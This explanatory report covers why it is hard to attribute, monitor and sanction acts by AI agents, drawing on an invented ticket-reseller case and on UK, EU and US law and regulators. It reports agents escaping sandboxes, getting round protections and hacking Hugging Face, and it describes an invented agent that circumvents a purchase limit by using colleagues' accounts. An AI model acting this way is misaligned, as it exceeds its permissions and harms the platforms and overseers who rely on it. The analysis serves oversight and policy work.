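# Why it is hard to monitor AI agents for compliance with rules: attribution, speed and reproduced account identities

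## What must be known before a rule can be enforced against an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as browsing, buying, posting or running code, with limited human direction. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ordinary software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the two working in a loop. The model plans a step, the software turns the plan into an action such as a click or a payment, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. A person sets the goal, but nobody has to approve or even see the steps that follow.

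Consumer law, banking regulation and website terms already cover much of what agents do. These rules bind people and companies, since software can't pay a fine or lose a licence. Enforcing a rule against an agent therefore requires finding out what it did and reaching somebody who is responsible for it. This is difficult for three reasons. It is hard to tell who is behind an agent's act. Agents act faster, and in more intricate ways, than people can review. And when software uses a person's account or closely copies it, a website can treat the software as the person.

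### An invented case

A concert site limits each person to four tickets. A reseller has the logins of ten customers, who shared them so that it could buy them tickets to popular shows. When one of these shows goes on sale, the reseller tells an AI agent to get as many floor seats as it can for under $200 each. Within two minutes, the agent signs in to all ten accounts and buys four tickets with each. Six of the 40 tickets go to customers who had asked for them. The reseller lists the other 34 at three times the price.

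The reseller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It is also the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the agent in its own activity. The customers who asked for those six tickets have some claim to be principals too. The principal and the deployer are often different parties. When a travel firm runs a booking agent, the firm is the deployer and the client who wants the flight is the principal. The provider is the company that developed the model or the agent and put it on the market. The concert site is the platform, meaning a website, app or service on which an agent acts, usually through an account. Usage varies, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users the "deployer", which in the terms used here is often the provider.

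A platform recognises its users by credentials, which are passwords, keys, tokens or certificates that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. After a login, the site opens a session, during which it treats every request from that browser as the same user's and does not ask for the password again. The credentials, the open session, the profile, the device and the user's habits together make up an account identity. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper from a US think tank, point out that identity on the internet is largely based on such accounts, and that an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions. An ordinary login does not identify which agent is acting or for whom. To know that, the site would need an agent identifier, which is a label or signed certificate made for the purpose.

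### From the act to the sanction

Enforcement runs through six steps, and failure at any one of them can leave the rule without effect.

1. Somebody notices the act. Ten orders arrive in the rush of a sale, and a member of staff or a program at the concert site picks them out.
2. Somebody recognises it as a breach. Four tickets in one account look fine. Forty for one buyer do not.
3. An investigator identifies the agent, which means the software and also the particular running copy, or instance. Reid and colleagues treat each instance as a distinct entity, because each works from its own context. A popular model may be running in thousands of them at that moment.
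4. The investigator identifies the person or organisation answerable for the agent, in this case the reseller.
5. The investigator proves the connection with records that would stand up before a regulator or a court: the instruction, the logins, the orders and their times.
6. The site or the regulator stops the conduct, or punishes it, while that still makes a difference. Cancelling the 34 resale tickets on the day protects other fans. A fine two years later does not get them into the concert.

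These facts don't have to be established in a fixed sequence. Under a per-person limit, the site must know who the buyer was before it can tell whether a breach took place. If each of the ten customers had asked for four tickets, the same ten orders, placed by the same agent in the same two minutes, might have been ordinary purchases.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal register for agents, lists the questions that law must be able to answer about each act an agent performs, including for whom the agent acted, whether that person had authority for the act, and who is liable for any loss. It argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. For example, the customers' passwords gave the reseller's agent access to the concert site,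 but they are no evidence that the customers agreed to the purchase of 34 tickets for somebody else's stock.

### Who can watch, and how much

No party in the ticket case except the reseller has the whole story.

| Who | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Text going into and out of the model, the time of each exchange, the account that pays for it | What happened on the ticket site; what the customers agreed to |
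| Deployer (the reseller) | The instruction, the ten logins, the purchases, its own plans for the tickets | Very little, provided that it keeps records and reads them |
| Platform (the concert site) | Ten accounts, ten orders, payment details, devices, times | The instruction, the model, the agreement between reseller and customers |
| Regulator | Complaints, and records it can require the others to hand over | Whatever nobody reports or keeps |

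The biggest obstacle is that the provider and the platform each hold only part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an observability gap. The provider's logs tie each model call to an account, but when an outsider complains, the provider has no efficient way to find the right calls among the many sessions running at once. The affected service can see the act but cannot trace it to the account. In the ticket case, the concert site would not know which provider to ask, or even that a provider was involved. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) makes a similar point about a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients, where several parties hold data on what the agents did but do not share it.

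Some of those records may not exist. An activity log records an agent's actions, inputs and tool use, but only if someone chooses to keep one. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an agent can in principle see all its inputs but may choose not to store them, to protect users' privacy. They add that people can download some models and run them on their own hardware, without a provider monitoring them.

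That leaves the deployer, which has the fullest view. The reseller has a strong incentive not to report what it sees. An honest deployer would want to know about a breach, but it bought the agent so that nobody would have to watch the work.

A regulator can in principle assemble the necessary information, because it can demand records from everyone else, but it must first know that the records exist and who holds them.

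### Where each problem breaks the chain

Attribution means tying an act to the agent that did it and to the person or organisation answerable for it. Even if the concert site is certain that software placed the ten orders, its records lead only to ten customers' accounts, and the reseller appears in none of them. An investigator who found the reseller would still have to establish the delegation, which is what the principal gave the agent permission to do. "As many floor seats as you can" is an instruction to buy, but it is debatable whether it is also an instruction to ignore the limit. The trail is longer when an agent creates sub-agents, which are further agents that take over parts of the task. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had done this.

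Speed makes human oversight harder, where oversight means a person's ability to follow what an agent does, understand it and stop or reverse it. If a reviewer at the concert site needs ten minutes to check an order, checking what the agent buys in two minutes takes 100 minutes. If fifty resellers do the same, the checking takes more than 83 hours, but the tickets are on the resale market by lunchtime. A program can sort the orders faster, but, as Srikumar and Nguyen observe, a person still has to decide whether a flagged act was a violation or a defensible call. Stopping the agent late may also not help. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that emergency tools such as kill switches and rollbacks will always work on agents, especially where the agent's actions are irreversible. A resold ticket is a mild case of this, because the site can still cancel it, but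 at the expense of a stranger who bought it in good faith.

Complexity makes violations hard to detect, independently of speed. In the ticket case, the breach lies in how ten orders relate to one another, so a reviewer who read each order separately would find nothing wrong, even with unlimited time.

Identity reproduction is the automated use or copying of someone's account identity, with or without permission, so that software passes for that person. In the example, the customers gave the reseller permission, but the site still received ten logins that looked like ten people. This breaks the chain early, because a site that limits tickets per person in practice counts tickets per account, and every account stayed within the limit of four. It breaks the chain again when the investigator looks for someone to hold accountable. The account supplies the wrong person's name, payment history and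 home address, whereas after an anonymous act the investigator at least knows that a name is missing.

The three problems make one another worse. If the site becomes suspicious and suspends the ten accounts, it punishes the customers, some of whom received nothing, while the reseller can carry on with other customers' logins. Each suspended customer disputes the decision, which takes time from reviewers who were already 83 hours behind. While they work through the appeals, agents place more orders, some of which will lead to other innocent account holders. If the site suspends accounts faster to keep up, it spends less time per case finding out who was really buying and makes more of the same mistakes.

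### What ordinary software and human staff already posed

Much of this problem predates AI agents. The Justice Department says the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, a US law of 2016, aims to prevent brokers from buying large numbers of tickets and reselling them at inflated prices. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, sued a Maryland ticket operation for allegedly exceeding purchase limits for events including Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports on a larger case, which resembles the invented reseller's scheme on a far bigger scale. US authorities allege that a San Diego broker used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets for a single 2023 show, using overseas workers, virtual credit cards and disguised internet addresses, among other methods. They sued about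 three years after the concert.

Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers, like AI agents, leave a gap between an act and its author, and that existing methods of investigation are adequate for individual incidents. They worry about volume, because each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations and agents can generate cases faster than investigators can close them. Economists have long studied a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates a task knows less about how it is going than whoever carries it out. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies that theory to AI and finds the same problem. He is less confident that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it works at unprecedented speed and scale.

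Supervising AI agents differs from supervising staff. A company acts through its staff, and Blycha and colleagues note that a board can supervise them because both work at human speed. Employees also have jobs to lose, so one who hears that a colleague was dismissed for breaking purchase limits will probably be more careful. According to Blycha and colleagues, a sanction on an agent's deployer has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next. Internal permissions are also designed for employees. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), on AI agents in consumer finance, describes access reviews that found permissions with no role to justify them, because the rules were written for a person with defined job duties and the holder was an agent with a short, bounded task. Agents are also easier to add, since a broker has to recruit and pay a hundred more workers but needs only the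 computing budget to run a hundred more instances of an agent.

The other difference is how the breach comes about. Tang and Saadé contrast agents with older automation such as trading bots and ad-buying systems, whose possible actions an observer could mostly list in advance. An agent works out its steps as it goes. In a variant of the example, an honest company asks its agent for 12 seats for a staff outing, and the agent, which has access to colleagues' logins, spreads the order over three accounts to get round the limit of four. With a conventional script, an investigator could read the code, find the instruction to switch accounts and ask who wrote it. No one wrote such an instruction for the agent, and unless somebody kept its activity log, the company may be unable to explain its own purchase.

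## Who answers in law for what an agent does, and who checks?

A company will usually be legally responsible if its agent breaches a purchase limit, even if nobody told the agent to do so. It is harder to prove what happened, and to divide responsibility when one company trained the model, another built the agent and a third deployed it.

### What regulators have told companies

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its January 2026 report *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities, though the organisations that use them may try to blame them for errors. The ICO returned to the subject on 8 October, and Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

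The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that these are enquiries and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. The ICO is sure who must comply with UK data protection law but, as Neely points out, it admitted in the same announcement that the way companies currently train large models makes compliance technically difficult. It has taken the matter to the government.

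Three weeks later, on 30 October, it made a joint statement with three other UK regulators that it works with in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety. The statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual people, and what each regulator is already doing about them. A DRCF letter to ministers (2026) on 16 November gave the regulators' expectations of firms that bring such agents to market.

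A personal agent's actions can easily fall under all these regulators' remits. If it picks a loan for its owner and sends the lender her payslips, the FCA oversees the lending and the ICO oversees the use of her personal data. If a misleading advertisement led the agent to that lender, the CMA may also get involved. The CMA had already issued guidance in March for traders that deploy agents. According to the business site TechRound, UK regulators consistently say that most existing rules already apply and that the organisation that deploys an agent is accountable for complying with them.

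Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made much the same argument at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson wants to enforce existing consumer protection and product liability law before anyone considers new powers. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In his view, companies that describe agents in human terms are trying to escape liability for outcomes they caused.

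Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds that the investigation covers METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation reportedly focuses on safety controls, consumer data and incidents in which agents got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In one such incident over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The FTC has also served subpoenas on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena can get the FTC internal records that a business like the invented concert site has no power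 to demand, though it does not establish a breach.

Ferguson's comparison with a tool fits the ticket reseller, which told its agent to buy as many seats as it could. It fits less well for the honest company with the staff outing, because nobody there told the agent to use colleagues' accounts.

### Laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the concert site sued the honest company, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

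The UN's trade law commission has taken a similar approach to contracts in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend.

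Neither text makes the user liable for everything. A defendant under AB 316 can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the fault. Reed and colleagues point out that under the law's older models, too, somebody who appoints a human agent or runs a machine is responsible for what goes wrong only to the extent that the risk was foreseeable and the precautions were inadequate. A user's liability is therefore open to argument when the user sets an agent's goal but not its steps.

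### One agent, several companies

Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Most of the duties fall on the controller. The ICO warned in January that it may be harder to tell the two apart when several companies supply an agent (Wired-Gov, *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI*). By October it was asking the industry for evidence to inform a statutory code, including on who counts as a controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO is the firmest regulator on responsibility, but it has not yet settled how to assign it in the more complicated cases.

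The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns roles in more detail. It splits the provider's role between a model provider, which develops a general-purpose model, and a system provider, which turns a model into a product. The deployer is still whoever puts the product to use.

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants and book interviews. One company trained the model, a second sells the agent and a third runs the calendar service the agent uses. The calendar company then shortens its booking window to 48 hours. The agent, which has instructions to fill interview slots quickly, starts rejecting applicants who cannot come within two days, many of whom are single parents.

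| Role in the AI Act | In the hiring case | Main duties | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Document the model and inform the companies that build on it; for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks | That an employer is using the model to reject applicants |
| System provider | The company that sells the agent | Assess the product against the Act, register it, design it for human oversight, report serious incidents | How the model will behave with this employer's instructions and calendar |
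| Deployer | The employer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff, monitor the agent and suspend it if a serious risk appears | The model's known weaknesses; why the agent rejected anyone |

The calendar company holds none of these roles, although its change set off the problem. The employer has no reason to complain because it sees a full interview schedule, and the agent's seller sees a product running without errors.

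In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe a many-hands problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties and none of them has a complete view of the risk. The Act has three roles because several companies are involved, but it relies on companies further up the chain to tell those further down what they need to know. A model provider cannot fully anticipate a risk that appears only after someone combines its model with particular tools and instructions. The system provider must help its customers understand the agent's output, but the Act does not oblige the model provider to disclose enough for it to do so.

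Reed and colleagues find the same difficulty in sectors with their own regulators, such as banking. (They call the firm that uses the AI the "user", and reserve "deployer" for companies that adapt the model before it reaches the user.) A bank may not know about a risk in its agent because a supplier kept the information confidential or did not know that it had created the risk. The risk may also come from the way two suppliers' technologies interact, in which case it does not exist until the bank switches the agent on.

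British financial regulation already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank's business, so the regulator always has someone to question. But the FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, found that the regulator might be unable to identify who is in fact responsible for an AI system's decisions. The named manager may have had no practical control over what the agent did. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated firm as the main responsible party but sharing some of the burden with its suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, a supplier that such rules could cover, funded their research.

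### When the EU's duties apply

Most of the AI Act's demanding obligations apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, the products themselves, and systems intended for use in one of eight areas, including employment, education and the administration of justice. The hiring agent would qualify as high-risk, but the reseller's ticket agent probably would not, so most of the duties in the table would not apply to it.

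Many agents are harder to classify, because their risk category depends on intended use and an agent can do many things. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that analyses leasing contracts, which is ordinary office software until a lawsuit begins and its work comes close to weighing evidence for a court. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent, though they were working from a draft of the Act, so the figure may be too high for the final text. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

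A company can also change roles. If the employer had set a general office agent to screen applicants, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give the employer access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. A cautious provider will presumably put that in every contract, which would leave the employer with all the duties of a provider but little of the information needed to meet them.

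None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to follow to comply were late. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a postponement. Systems in the eight listed areas now have until 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until then, a rejected applicant would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination and data protection rules. The postponement does not affect the duties of model providers, which have applied since August 2025.

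### Who does the checking

Under the AI Act, the provider usually decides which category its own product falls into, works out which obligations follow and declares that it has met them. A regulator does not generally have to approve the system before it goes on sale. The standards also leave providers considerable freedom. For example, they include metrics and methods for accuracy but set no threshold for how accurate an agent must be.

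After that, two kinds of authority enforce the rules. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise product safety in each member state, cover high-risk systems, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, covers general-purpose models. When one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both, but it still needs national authorities for coercive measures on their territory. The hiring agent would have two supervisors, a national authority for the agent and the AI Office for the model inside it, because different companies made them.

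On paper, these authorities have extensive powers. They can demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can fine a company, order it to withdraw a system, or ask other businesses to cut off the connections customers use to reach the system. But first they need to know that something is wrong. They may learn this from a member of the public, a whistleblower, a company further down the chain or the Act's scientific panel. Otherwise they depend on the provider to report its own incidents.

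Providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt think this link will often be difficult to establish with agents, because the harm may come from a combination of model, tools and settings, and several companies may hold the relevant data. In the hiring case, the cause might be the calendar's new window, the instruction to fill slots quickly, or the way the model combined the two.

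For high-risk systems, the Act requires only a reasonable likelihood of a link between the system and the incident before the provider must report, and the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. But the company itself decides whether a link is likely, and it has little to gain from finding one. After reporting, the company must investigate, but the Act does not specifically require a system provider to tell the regulator what the investigation found. The Commission's voluntary code of practice includes more structured reporting for providers of the most capable models. When *Regulating AI Agents* appeared, 24 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

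The Act also does not give individuals a right to sue under it. They can bring claims under other laws, but supervision of the Act depends almost entirely on the authorities, which are short of staff. In late 2025, the AI Office had about 125 staff, against a target of 140, spread over six units. Only two of those units work on enforcing the rules on agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice proposed 100 people for the safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts at its national authority, while other member states were still deciding on theirs.

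For comparison, METR employs about 30 people and focuses almost exclusively on the dangers of advanced models acting as agents. The comparison slightly favors METR, because it builds its own tests and a regulator can hire outside evaluators. Pay is probably the harder problem to fix. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, senior technical posts at the AI Office pay between $52,000 and $109,000 a year. The UK's AI Security Institute offers $126,000 to $175,000, METR up to $340,000, and the European offices of leading AI companies commonly up to $422,000 before shares. The AI Office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power that serious testing requires.

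### Reporting deadlines and the speed of agents

Laws in two US states apply to developers rather than systems, so regulators don't have to determine what an agent is intended for. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, gives both deadlines. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system will generally also have up to 15 days.

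The reseller's agent could repeat its two-minute purchase 2,160 times in 72 hours and 10,800 times in 15 days. The real delay would be longer, because the period begins only when the developer learns of the incident, and it never begins if nobody notices the incident.

But a report after three days can still lead a regulator to warn other companies, or a developer to correct a fault in every copy of its model, even though these laws were not designed to stop an agent in the middle of a task. For everyday enforcement, their narrow scope is a bigger weakness than the delay. A critical safety incident means something on the scale of a model that escapes its developer's control and injures people, so forty resold tickets would not qualify. The duty to report also falls only on large developers, so neither the reseller, which knows exactly what happened, nor a small company that builds a highly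 capable agent has to tell anyone.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ferguson would apply existing laws and consider new ones only if those fail. Neely took a similar position on the morning of 8 October, arguing that existing law already covered most of the harm done by agents and that executives should write down who answers for each agent's actions. That evening, after reading the ICO's announcement, he still thought companies could name a responsible person straight away, but he now thought it an open question whether the law would work well enough in practice.

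Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, takes the opposing view that liability for agents has essential gaps, above all for the companies that develop the models. There is less room for disagreement about deployers, since both California's law and the regulators' statements apply to them. The dispute is mainly about how far responsibility extends up the supply chain from the deployer.

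The FTC's record gives some support to Rossini. In 2024 it penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because other people might use a general tool to deceive. By the end of 2025 he was chair and the FTC had cancelled the order. On that reasoning, the FTC would be unlikely to penalise the company behind the reseller's model.

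The current investigation does not necessarily mean that Ferguson has changed his mind. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was no customer to blame. Even a finding against OpenAI would leave it unclear when a developer must answer for an agent that somebody else runs.

Hacking law has a different gap. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, gave to a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026. Ohm accepts that agents' actions are not independent of the people who created them. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If an agent breaks into a system while pursuing a harmless goal, there may be no person who intended the break-in, and so no offender to prosecute, even when the developer is known.

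AB 316 covers developers by name and is the clearest answer to Rossini's objection. Its effect will depend on the defences it leaves open. A developer can argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did, although this will become less convincing as companies report more incidents and the same failures recur. The defence that somebody else caused the harm may remain convincing for longer. In the hiring case, the model's developer could point to the employer's instruction or the calendar company's change, and a rejected applicant could rebut this only with records that other companies hold.

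## Why is it hard to trace an act to the agent and person behind it?

Even where the law is clear about who should pay, someone still has to find out whose agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides this task into two. "Thin" identity ties each of an agent's acts to a human principal, while "thick" identity distinguishes agents from one another by sorting AI systems into units that last over time and have coherent goals.

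A regulator needs only thin identity to fine the ticket reseller. It doesn't matter which copy of the agent placed which order, as long as every copy was working for the reseller. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the "know your customer" rules that make banks tie transactions to identifiable people. Thick identity matters when an authority wants to act on the agent itself, for example by withdrawing its permissions or confiscating its funds, because without it the authority may penalise the wrong agent.

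Lawyers disagree about whether the law needs thick identity. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. They reply that agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, so penalties for humans will not prevent all the harm. The rules now in force are closer to Balkin's view, since they bind people and companies. But even thin identity requires telling agents apart to some degree. If two companies' agents reach a website through the same service, the site has to tell them apart before it can blame either company.

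### Copies, sub-agents and vanished instances

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up her slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in another company's model, a cluster of small open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI visits her because her home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist. The larger assistants all report that they stayed within her instructions, and nobody recognises the agent whose name and build number appear on one of the approvals.

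An investigator could count the assistant and its copies as one agent, because they began as the same system, or as 18, because each then had its own task and memory. The investigator could not tell which of them approved the change by comparing their behaviour, because they all ran on the same model.

Sub-agents add steps between an act and the person behind it. The user asked for a faster connection, the assistant wrote instructions for its copies, and the copies wrote further instructions for the small agents. Even a complete record of what one small agent received might not mention the user.

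An act is also hard to trace when the agent instance behind it no longer exists. A human suspect will usually still be around three months later, but an agent instance may exist for only two minutes, and unless somebody saved its inputs and actions, there is nothing left to examine. An investigator could run the same model again with the same instructions, but models don't always act the same way twice, and the websites involved will have changed.

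To solve both identity problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run.

### From a network address to a principal

An investigator starts with whatever the platform recorded and works back. For a single order in the ticket case, that means tracing a network address to an account, then to a credential, an agent instance, a deployer and finally a principal. The trace can fail at any of these five steps.

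| Link | What the concert site needs to learn | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Network address to account | Which accounts bought from this address | Agents often run on rented servers, where many unrelated customers can share an address |
| Account to credential | Which login opened the session, and who had it | The customer and the reseller both have the password |
| Credential to agent instance | Which running copy used the login | Several agents use one login at the same time |
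| Agent instance to deployer | Who was running that copy | The requests came through an intermediary, or the model ran on private hardware |
| Deployer to principal | For whom the deployer was acting | The agent takes instructions from several people |

Acts would be much easier to trace if agents identified themselves, but few do. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. In 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate, the agent did not verifiably disclose its identity or whom it was acting for. Arkose also surveyed 300 business leaders in February, and only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The company has a commercial interest in both findings, and the survey measured confidence rather than ability. Even if the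 true share of undisclosed sessions were much lower, most sites would still have to work out for themselves whose agent had visited.

The concert site's records may cover the first two links. For the rest, the site needs evidence from companies with which it has no contract. One of these may be a hosted gateway, a service that forwards many customers' requests to model providers through its own account. If the reseller's agent used a gateway, the model provider's logs might show only the gateway's name. The site would then have to ask the gateway which customer sent the requests, and the gateway might not have kept a record.

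If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, there may be no provider to ask, so the investigator would have to look for the computer that ran it. The hosting company should have billing records if the reseller rented the computer, but there would be none if it was in the reseller's office. Identifying the model would not help much, because thousands of people may have a copy.

When an agent has several users, it can be hard to tell which of them is responsible for what it did. Suppose a sales team of twelve shares an agent that has a login for a supplier's website. One colleague asks it to compare prices. Another has told it to keep a local copy of anything the team uses often. The agent downloads the supplier's entire price list, which the website's terms forbid. The supplier can trace the download to the company, and the company will probably have to answer for it. But the company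 will find it harder to decide which employee was responsible, because neither asked for what the agent did and the company's log may not record who gave which instruction.

Companies that hold the missing records may also have good reasons not to share them. A hosting company owes its customers confidentiality and can't open its files to every website with a complaint. A court or regulator can order it to, but that takes time, the order may have no force abroad, and the company may have deleted the logs by then. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the parties share. An organisation can inspect every agent in a system that it governs alone. Organisations that share an environment have to rely on agreed rules. The open internet, where the concert site meets the reseller's agent, has no central authority.

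### How uncertainty accumulates

An investigator can be fairly sure of each link in the trail and still have considerable doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each of the five links is right 95% of the time and they fail independently. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 investigations, about 226 would end with the wrong name or no name.

If several agents share a login and the investigator has only a 50% chance of picking the right agent, the chance of correctly tracing an act to its principal falls to 41%, even if the other four links in the chain are each 95% reliable. To be 95% sure of the principal, the investigator would need each of the five links to be about 99% reliable.

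These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how reliable the links are. The assumption that the links fail independently is also questionable. The trail would be right 95% of the time if all five links always failed in the same cases, and 75% of the time if no two ever failed in the same case. The 77% figure is therefore close to the worst possible result for five links that are each 95% reliable.

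Whether 77% accuracy is enough depends on what the attribution is used for. It would satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court should not convict with a 23% chance of error. A platform that suspends accounts automatically could suspend hundreds of customers who did nothing wrong.

### Unclear decision-makers in consumer lending

Tracing can also fail inside a company, even when everybody knows who deployed the agent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes a group of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product and logged in through service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. When several agents share a service account, the account name in a log does not show which of them acted.

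The lending decisions were also hard to trace. US law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific main reasons it actually used. But a coordinating agent can delegate the search for documents to a sub-agent, whose findings then influence the decision. The audit trail does not make clear which agent made the decision or what each document contributed. The applicant knows which lender to complain to, but the lender may be unable to explain the rejection accurately.

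The lender had logs of the tools its agents had used but could not match them to individual applicants' cases. An internal audit discovered this, not a test with simulated attacks. The deployment's documents also included an outdated policy, which led the agents to demand checks that customers no longer needed. To find everyone affected, the lender would have to know in which cases the agents had relied on the old policy.

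The remedy was to record the messages agents sent one another, in addition to each model's inputs and outputs, and to attach a case number to every step. The evidence comes from one deployment, described by its builders, who do not report how often tracing failed. But nothing about the failure seems specific to lending, and it happened without an attacker and even though logs existed.

### What the EU's logging rules would keep

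The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty. High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control. Deployers must keep them for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, the company BAUER GROUP's notes on complying with the Act.

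These logs could help an applicant whom the hiring agent rejected. They would probably record when the agent ran, what the calendar service returned and whom the agent rejected. A lawyer could use them to show that the rejections began when the booking window shrank to 48 hours.

These logs would be less useful for finding the person behind an instruction. For most systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain. It requires logs to record events relevant to three purposes, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in operation. Identifying who gave an instruction is not one of them. The Act does set minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the identity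 of the people who verified the results, who may not be the people who ordered the search.

Companies typically log inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the broader argument that these records are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. The hiring agent's log might contain the instruction to fill interview slots quickly without indicating whether the head of personnel or a temporary assistant wrote it. An employer could easily record who wrote it, but would have to think of doing so before the dispute.

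The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this kind of enforcement. US authorities sued the San Diego ticket broker about three years after the concert, and a deployer that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then. The reseller's agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the reseller would have no duty to keep logs at all. The authorities could demand an employer's logs, but the Act doesn't give that right to a website that wants to know whose agent it has been dealing with.

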